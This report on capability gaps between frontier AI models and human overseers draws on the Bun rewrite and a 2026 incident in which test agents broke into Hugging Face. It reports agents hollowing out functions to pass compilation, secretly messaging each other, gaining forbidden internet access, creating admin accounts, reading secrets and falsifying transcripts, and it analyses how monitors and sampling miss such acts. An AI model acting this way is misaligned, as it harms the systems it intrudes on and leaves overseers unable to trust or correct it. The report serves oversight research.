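# Which capability gaps current frontier models already open over human overseers

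## What an overseer does and how a capability gap is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. An overseer is the person or team, with whatever tools they have, who must judge, correct or stop such a model's work. A capability gap is the difference between the model and the overseer on one stated ability, and it can favour either side. These gaps matter more as companies let models work as agents, which act through tools over many steps while a person watches or checks the work afterwards.

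A software project from May 2026 shows what overseeing AI can involve. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, wanted to move its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out a large class of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude, about 64 at the peak, translated the code in eleven days. At the end, Sumner approved a single pull request (a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review) that added 1,009,272 lines. Reading those lines at one per second, day and night, would take more than eleven days, and Sumner doesn't claim to have read them all.

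He still had four things to do. He had to *notice* what the agents were doing. When he told them to get the code to compile, they emptied out functions that produced errors and began writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. He spotted both and changed the instructions. He had to *understand* the result, which was easier because of an early decision to make the translation mechanical, so that he could put old and new code side by side and follow one from the other. He had to *judge* whether the code was right, using a test suite with more than a million individual checks and further copies of Claude assigned only to find faults in what the first copies wrote. And he had to be able to *stop or undo* things in time. Minutes into the main run, agents were issuing commands that disturbed one another's files, and he had the workflow rewritten to forbid this. He later merged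 the change without releasing it as a new version.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then didn't), all since fixed. In one, the agents had left a placeholder number in the code, with a plain-English comment marking it as such, although two reviewing agents had gone over every line. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. In another, a necessary step ran in the developers' debug builds but was missing from the release builds that users run.

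This is Sumner's own account, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a Bun version number newer than any regular Bun release at the time. This supports the claim that the new version was in use, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

The four tasks are close to what *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) requires of real-time human oversight, which is that the supervisor detect failures, understand the system, and be able to step in before harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meet these conditions for code that language models write, since even a system's developers often don't know what a change to it will do. The Bun case partly supports their doubt, because Sumner supervised the procedure that produced the code but relied on tests for most of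 the code itself.

To stop a model, an overseer also needs authority. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis of who holds which powers inside AI companies. One named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit ends, but the public record doesn't show who would withdraw it.

### What there is to look at

An overseer can examine a model's outputs, such as the finished code or the answer, and logs of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the sites it contacted. The overseer can also examine the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Researchers can train small classifiers on these activations to flag particular states. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*,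 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds the messages agents send each other to this list.

These sources serve different tasks. A log helps an overseer notice what an agent did, provided somebody has time to read it, and the Bun translation produced 6,778 commits (saved changes). A log rarely shows why the agent did something, so the chain of thought is useful for that. Judging an output requires competence in the subject, whatever else the overseer can see. Sumner gave his reviewing agents the change but not the reasoning behind it, because he wanted them to look for faults without the author's case for merging.

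### Why "smarter than the overseer" is not one quantity

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty and calculating what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms. The results would form a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper recommends measuring speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking.

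Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a comparison with general human ability, but it is less suited to oversight. A model could outperform 99 percent of adults at chemistry and still perform worse than the chemist who approves its work.

Capability gaps are measured in units that don't convert into one another. Speed is measured in words or lines per minute, knowledge in the share of questions answered correctly, task length in hours of skilled human work, and persuasion in points of attitude change on a survey scale. A model's lead on one of these measures may leave most of the overseer's job unchanged. If a model writes a hundred times faster than its overseer, it is harder to stop in time, but any single page is as easy to judge as before. A very persuasive model can mislead an overseer who asks it whether its work is sound, but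 its persuasiveness doesn't affect the result of a test suite.

### Three distinctions

The size of a capability gap depends heavily on whether the model is compared with one unaided person or a team with time and tools. Sumner was one engineer, but he had a test suite developed over years and several dozen copies of the model he was supervising. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can catch mistakes people make because they are fallible, but not mistakes they lack the understanding to recognise. The placeholder in Bun looks like the first kind, since its own comment revealed the problem.

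Producing an answer and checking one are separate abilities, so an overseer may still be able to check work that only the model could produce. For example, a person who could never have found a proof can run it through a proof checker in seconds. Much of the hope for supervising stronger systems, including through scalable oversight methods, rests on checking being easier than producing. In ordinary software, it was easier until coding agents arrived. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, because experienced engineers happened to review new code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it and so kept up without any special effort. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source data project DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that one account opened twelve pull requests there in under three hours, and that creating a request now takes much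 less effort than reviewing it. He also keeps seeing code that is correct but solves a problem nobody has. Such code passes its tests because they check whether it does what its author intended, not whether anyone needed it. How easy a piece of work is to check therefore depends on which property is being checked.

What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, and include among them a model's willingness to take risks and its usual ways of solving problems. In Bun, for example, the agents tended to empty out functions as a shortcut, but they wrote those functions within hours of one edit to their instructions, which showed that they had been able to. A capability test measures only what a model can do, so an overseer needs to watch real work to find out what it tends to do.

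### Where the human figures come from

Most measurements of a capability gap use a human baseline, meaning people's results on the same tasks. The people tested vary widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a lay baseline of 424 online workers, who each answered about 18 items in 53 minutes and were paid £15 an hour. They could use the internet and AI tools but could not rely on AI alone.

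*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, sets a much more demanding human baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task and paid them for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two of them then attempted each task with the same time and computing budget as the AI, using an AI model to write their code. The best human attempt is the baseline. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build AI applications, gave two people per task a soft limit of four hours and also allowed them an AI assistant. The agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead overall. With two people per task, the result depends on which of them the agent is compared with.

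METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A fitted curve then gives the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's own working time, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The professionals are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. This matters a lot for oversight because the overseer often does know the project, as Sumner did, having written the original Bun.

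When nobody can collect a baseline, panels of experts grade the model's work or estimate how hard a task is. Even METR relies on estimates for its longest tasks. When it announced its current task suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

Randomised trials measure how a model affects people. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk with, for example, a model or a human campaigner, then compare the two groups' attitudes. Work records cover real jobs over long periods. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* summarises a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which developers with AI produced 30 percent more code, while the time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. These records show that reviewing and merging slowed down, but it is harder to tell from them whether the cause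 was more code, worse code or more careful reviewers.

### How the figures go wrong

A test saturates when models get nearly everything right, and after that its scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR warns that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Details of the statistics also begin to matter near the ceiling. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's model can manage without writing out its reasoning, but the model came so close to a full score that the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

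Weak human baselines bias comparisons in the model's favour, and the problem is not new. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, re-examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems beat people in six. The human scores often came from a fraction of the items, 3 percent in one task. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were also wrong. One passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" for the question whether washing your hair with it is bad, so a careful human reader loses the point.

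Hiring better-paid professionals has not solved the problem. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the success rates of METR's human participants, which fall on long tasks, instead of a fixed 50 percent. METR downplays those rates because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much the result depends on their motivation. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The projected date at which models reach human level would move far less, from early to late 2026, so a poor baseline may distort the size of a gap more than its trend.

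Self-reported figures need a different kind of caution. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in a baseline, their qualifications and the conditions they worked under. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Overseers also report on themselves. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 26 percent were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

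### Which way each gap runs

Models work far faster than people and can run in far greater numbers. A model has broader knowledge than any one person, though its advantage is less clear over a team of specialists with time to look things up. Models have matched or passed experts on problems with a quick mechanical check, while people still lead in open-ended judgment. The same split appears in the length of tasks each can complete. A model can hold more text in memory at once than any reader could, but a person learns more from one month's work to the next. Models now persuade better than expert humans in written conversation. They also recognise tests more often than they used to, which affects the other measurements because they may behave differently when they recognise one.

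## Speed and the number of copies running

Throughput is the amount of work a person or system does in a given time. For oversight, the most important throughput comparison is between how fast a model writes and how fast its overseer reads. When the model is faster, the overseer has to slow it down, leave some of its work unread, or have another system read it. In conversation, speed also lets a model put more claims into each reply, which may explain much of its advantage in persuasion.

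Developers count a model's output in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The estimates below assume that a token averages three quarters of an English word and that an overseer reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult reading prose. Code and technical logs take longer to read, so the estimates overstate how fast an overseer can review them.

### One copy and many copies

Sumner reports that the copies of Claude translating Bun generated 690 million output tokens before the merge. Over eleven days, the copies together averaged about 44,000 tokens, or 33,000 words, a minute, which is about 136 times as fast as one person reads.

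If 64 copies shared that output equally, each wrote about 510 words a minute, only about twice human reading speed. A busy copy wrote faster than this, because 64 was the peak number and copies spent some of their time waiting. Most of the gap still came from the number of copies, so an overseer who skims might just keep up with one agent but not with 64.

The work also came in bursts and at all hours. The copies made 695 commits in the busiest hour, and 306 between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May. But adding copies has limits. The machine they worked on ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes.

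### Tens of thousands of agents

Anthropic runs far more agents than this in its own research. By its own count, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent wrote at the average pace of a copy in the Bun project, keeping up would take about 64,000 people reading without a break.

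The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic also counted more than a billion agent decisions that month, or over 370 a second. A person who spent one second on each decision would need almost 32 years to get through them.

People at Anthropic therefore look at very little of this activity. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and picks out about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. The figures in Mint don't include how many problems the monitors missed, so it is hard to tell whether the right cases reach people.

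Coding activity has also grown quickly outside the AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about fourteen times the earlier rate. Agents may save their work more often than people do, so commits probably overstate the growth in finished software. But somebody still has to review what the agents produce, and The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

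### What it would take to read Bun

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines of code an hour and works 40 hours a week. The time needed to read Bun's code depends on which lines the reviewer counts.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Hours | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Zig code, without comments | 535,496 | 1,340 | 33 |
| The Rust code as of July 2026 | about 780,000 | 1,950 | 49 |
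| All the lines added in the merged change | 1,009,272 | 2,520 | 63 |

Even by the smallest count, reading the output would take about 21 times as long as the eleven days the translation took. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping pace would have required 195 such reviewers.

Reading every added line would still have been feasible, however. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 hours, to do the translation by hand. The reading would have taken less than half that time, so three reviewers could have finished in about five months. The project would still have saved a lot of labour, but it would have lost most of its speed. The reading would probably also have cost more than the model's work, which came to about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $65 for each hour of reading.

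Sumner spent his time on work that affected many lines at once. He read the guide that told the copies how to turn Zig patterns into Rust, and he tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new code, and he read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

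After the merge, the team set up automatic tests that constantly feed unusual input to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). These tests have run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, which people review. People have little to read because a machine can easily recognise a crash without their help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how quickly that behaviour grew.

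OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Within a few hours of the first message, on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about nine a minute, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

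Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, flagged the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

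OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about other activity, which the agents had directed at OpenAI's own systems. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

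The number of agents doesn't fully explain the delay, because OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a run of the same cybersecurity test. Staff investigated, found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity made the service fail, another alert led staff to take it offline and revoke the agents' access. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand why the messages mattered.

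OpenAI's software detected some of what was happening in time, and people looked into it, but they didn't understand what they had found or how serious it was. When agents can send a thousand messages in an evening, people have very little time to correct such a misjudgement.

The number of copies also made the model harder to stop, because an overseer first needs to know everywhere a model is running. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models. They later found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

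Even after the incident, the records were too long for anyone to simply read through. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models and gave much of the analysis to agents that they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. AI can therefore help an overseer catch up, but only if the overseer has a suitable model ready.

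Since OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Slowing down, sampling and reading later

Speed alone may not be a concern, because an overseer doesn't have to work at the model's pace. The company running the agents can slow them down, people can read a sample of the work, or a system can log everything for someone to read later. Each of these measures works under some conditions.

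A company can slow agents down by running fewer of them or by making them wait for permission. OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes if a problem appears and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop. At the rate Anthropic reports for August, its own agents make about 670,000 decisions in 30 minutes. The automatic pause is probably more useful than the alert because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake or at work, and the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend. But a pause wouldn't help if staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, as they did in June.

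Sampling works when problems are common. If a share *p* of transcripts contains a problem, a random sample of *n* transcripts includes at least one problematic transcript with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, an overseer needs to read about 3/*p* transcripts. That is about 300 transcripts if one in 100 has a problem, but about 141,000 if one in 47,000 does, which is the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocks decisions.

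By this calculation, sampling could have caught the message board at OpenAI. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used it, so a random sample of 300 transcripts would very probably have included at least one of them. Reading 300 very long transcripts is a lot of work, but a team could do it with help from AI. The team would still have had to recognise the messages as a serious problem.

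The Bun project also shows that sampling can miss an error that occurs only once. Sumner didn't need to read every file to notice that his agents were emptying out functions, because they did it repeatedly. But the placeholder number that later caused failures was a single line, so someone who read a random tenth of the code would have had a one in ten chance of seeing it.

Logging everything and reading it later works when the overseer can still undo what the agents did. Sumner had merged the Rust code without releasing it, so for a while he could still fix or withdraw it. But Claude Code began to use the Rust version on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. By then, one reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would have read about 8 percent of the change. Willison concluded from his own copy that the new code was running on millions of devices. An update can replace a faulty line on those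 devices, but it can't recover data the fault has already destroyed.

Some actions leave no such period. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Both companies replaced or revoked credentials, but changing a password doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with it, or recover a file the intruder has copied elsewhere. A log helps establish the damage afterward, when it is too late to prevent it.

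The log also has to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The falsification they saw was all small in scale, and they could still work out what had happened. But an overseer who plans to read the log later needs to keep it where the agents can't change it.

This suggests a compromise in which agents work at full speed on anything people can reverse but wait for approval before doing anything else, such as releasing software or sending data outside the company. This would have suited the Bun project well, but it would have been much harder to apply in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the open internet, so it had no reason to require approval for actions it believed they couldn't take.

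## Breadth of knowledge

Making an agent wait for approval only helps if the approver can judge its work. An overseer who isn't a chemist may not be able to tell whether a proposed synthesis would work, however long the agent waits. Researchers measure this kind of gap by comparing models' scores with people's on hard questions that specialists write and answer in advance.

### Questions that a web search can't answer

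GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a widely used test. According to LabIndex, an anonymous website that describes AI tests, GPQA was made for experiments in scalable oversight, in which people try to supervise AI that may know more than they do.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting errors that the experts identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

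An overseer judging work outside their own field is in much the same position as the second group. Choosing between four answers is a form of checking, because the right one is on the page. Yet after half an hour of searching, these people scored only nine points above guessing. Unlike them, an overseer often has a model's explanation to examine, which could help or mislead.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the test came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96 percent for the model of the same name. The six models in OpenAI's table are within 3.4 points of one another, or about seven questions. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, no longer gives GPQA Diamond to new ones because scores have saturated. According to LabIndex,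 the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the questions are invalid, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

The 96 percent and the experts' 65 percent can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of questions. Diamond includes only questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly. A new group of experts would probably score between 65 and 100 percent. The models' lead over non-experts is much clearer, since Diamond contains the questions that non-experts found hardest.

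### A broader exam with a faulty answer key

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring near the maximum on older tests. *Nature* published it in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions.

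Models do less well here. In OpenAI's table, where models could use tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported 55.5 percent for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, on the 2,158 questions without images. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8 percent, so test conditions can affect scores as much as the choice of model does.

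Some of the models' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check every question. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. One faulty question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than all of them, because of small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic, but in theory the answer is all of them.

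The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 8 to 11 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Many other repairs affected only the reference explanation, which isn't scored. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they found errors partly by checking where models disagreed with the answer key. This method was less likely to catch a wrong answer in the key if models gave the same answer, so the new key may favour models slightly, although human experts made the final decisions.

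Even on the corrected exam, the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48.2 percent. Newer models would presumably do better.

### Comparisons with PhD-level scientists

Both exams ask for short answers that are easy to grade. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers work closer to the kind of help a scientist would ask a colleague for. It compares models released up to October 2025 with people who have relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience.

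The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, which it keeps private. They cover designing experiments, laboratory techniques and reading the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first passed the biology experts in early 2024, and the best model now scores about 61 percent in biology, roughly 1.6 times the experts' score.

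The gap is wider on troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong. In biology, experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored about 83 percent. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on troubleshooting questions that included photographs, for example of bacteria growing in a dish.

The third comparison covers protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Models write one in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. AI judges score the protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. Models began producing feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

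AI judges also graded the troubleshooting answers. The UK AI Security Institute says checking the quality of such judges is still a major part of its work. If the judges give higher scores to answers written the way models write, the models' lead is smaller than it looks.

### Breadth and depth

These results make it very unlikely that any one overseer can match a frontier model's breadth. The non-experts tested on GPQA were highly skilled and had time and web access, but they still got two thirds of the questions wrong. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects, and a person who knew three of them thoroughly would have little relevant knowledge for the rest.

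The evidence on depth is more mixed. A biology PhD covers a small part of biology, so the experts' 38 percent may reflect the range of the questions as much as how well each expert knows their own subject. A fairer test of depth would compare a model with someone who works on the exact topic of the question. Humanity's Last Exam comes close, because each contributor wrote questions in their own specialism. The best models still disagree with the answer key on more than a third of these questions. The contributor was wrong in some of these cases, but probably not in most.

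Models also do worse when they have to apply their knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1 percent on GeneBench Pro and 49.3 percent on MedChemBench, two specialist science tests. A specialist could score much higher, but the table includes no human scores to show whether specialists do.

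This may change quickly. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of carrying out scientific work on a computer.

A specialist overseer can still add something within their own field. But a model's work often crosses several fields, and the specialist is an expert in only one of them.

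### Whether knowledge turns into results

The UK institute also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model than if they had only the internet. A randomised trial then tested whether access to models helps novices physically carry out such work.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

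Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

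So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent to succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large benefit unlikely for these users and models. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained scientists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question.

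The trial also suggests some reasons why the models' knowledge didn't lead to better results. In a task that involved assembling DNA, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer. Some of the knowledge the tasks required was also physical, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

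Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's report that novices in its own studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. The institute hasn't yet published most of the details.

The participants were using models rather than overseeing them, and the trial didn't count how many wrong answers they accepted. But they depended on a source they couldn't judge, as an overseer outside their own field does. They could also send in their DNA for sequencing and learn within 24 hours whether it was right, while many overseers, such as those reading a model's literature review, get no such feedback.

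### Confident errors

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model marks it as uncertain. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70 percent confidence in each, about 70 of them are correct.

Zhai and colleagues asked models for their confidence on each question of Humanity's Last Exam. A model's calibration error is roughly the typical distance, in percentage points, between its stated confidence and its accuracy, so zero would be perfect.

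| Model | Correct, corrected exam | Calibration error, original exam | Calibration error, corrected exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

Part of the apparent overconfidence came from the faulty answer key, which marked some confident, correct answers wrong. But the calibration errors remain large after the corrections. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got almost the same share of questions right, yet Gemini's confidence was a much worse guide to whether its answers were correct. An overseer therefore can't infer from a model's high test score that its confidence is reliable. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the questions are far harder than most user requests.

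On ordinary requests, errors are much rarer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's finding that, with web search turned on, 6.2 percent of GPT-5.2's answers to real ChatGPT requests contained at least one error. Other models checked the answers, so the count would have missed any error they shared with GPT-5.2. Even at this rate, a report that relied on ten such answers would have a 47 percent chance of using at least one with an error, assuming errors were independent. An overseer who doesn't know the subject would have no obvious way to tell which answers were wrong.

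More recent figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 4.2 percent on an internal "hallucination" test, down from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying text suggests that this test measures false claims about the model's own capabilities, so the score probably isn't a rate of factual error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more useful test of 3,000 questions, which scores accuracy and hallucination separately so that broad knowledge doesn't mask a tendency to make things up.

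### What an overseer can do without the knowledge

The most direct remedy is to ask people who know the subject. One adviser may not be enough, since GPQA's experts missed about a third of the questions in their own fields. Panels are more reliable but slow and expensive. To check one exam, Zhai and colleagues had outside specialists review the questions, two independent teams propose repairs, and their own experts decide between them. They still left 28 percent of the questions unsettled. A company that lets a model work across many fields would need a panel for each one, and again whenever the work changed.

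Asking the model for its sources takes less effort. This works well when a source states the fact in question, because the overseer only has to read the passage, but less well when the answer depends on combining several facts or knowing which of two methods applies. GPQA's non-experts could use any public source and still got most questions wrong.

An overseer can also mix in questions whose answers they know, to estimate how often a model is wrong in a particular field. The estimate shows how much checking the model's other answers need, but not which of them are wrong. It is rough unless there are many questions. If a model gets 10 out of 100 wrong, its true error rate could be from about 5 to 18 percent.

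Good questions are costly too. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set, so 100 questions at that price would cost $20,000. Scale AI also paid people to report errors until March 2025, but Zhai and colleagues later found many more. Once questions are public, models may learn the answers in training, so Scale AI keeps a separate private set, and an overseer would have to do the same.

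## Problem solving with and without a quick check

On checkable tasks, an overseer can check a model's answer without knowing it in advance. For example, a computer can run code against tests, or confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. On judgment tasks, such as choosing what to research or deciding whether an experiment has settled a question, success is ill-defined, slow to appear or a matter of expert assessment. Models have improved fastest on checkable tasks, probably because of how developers train them.

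### Why checkable work improved first

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This works without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem, as long as the program can score every attempt quickly, cheaply and mostly correctly.

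Mathematics and programming suit this method. A program can compare a final answer with the right one, or run software tests in seconds. Proofs were harder to score until researchers began using Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In a Lean community forum discussion (2025), Justin Asher explains that research groups used software to translate large numbers of problems into Lean, then trained models on them using the checker's results. Newer models write Lean more like people do, and they can check each step as they go.

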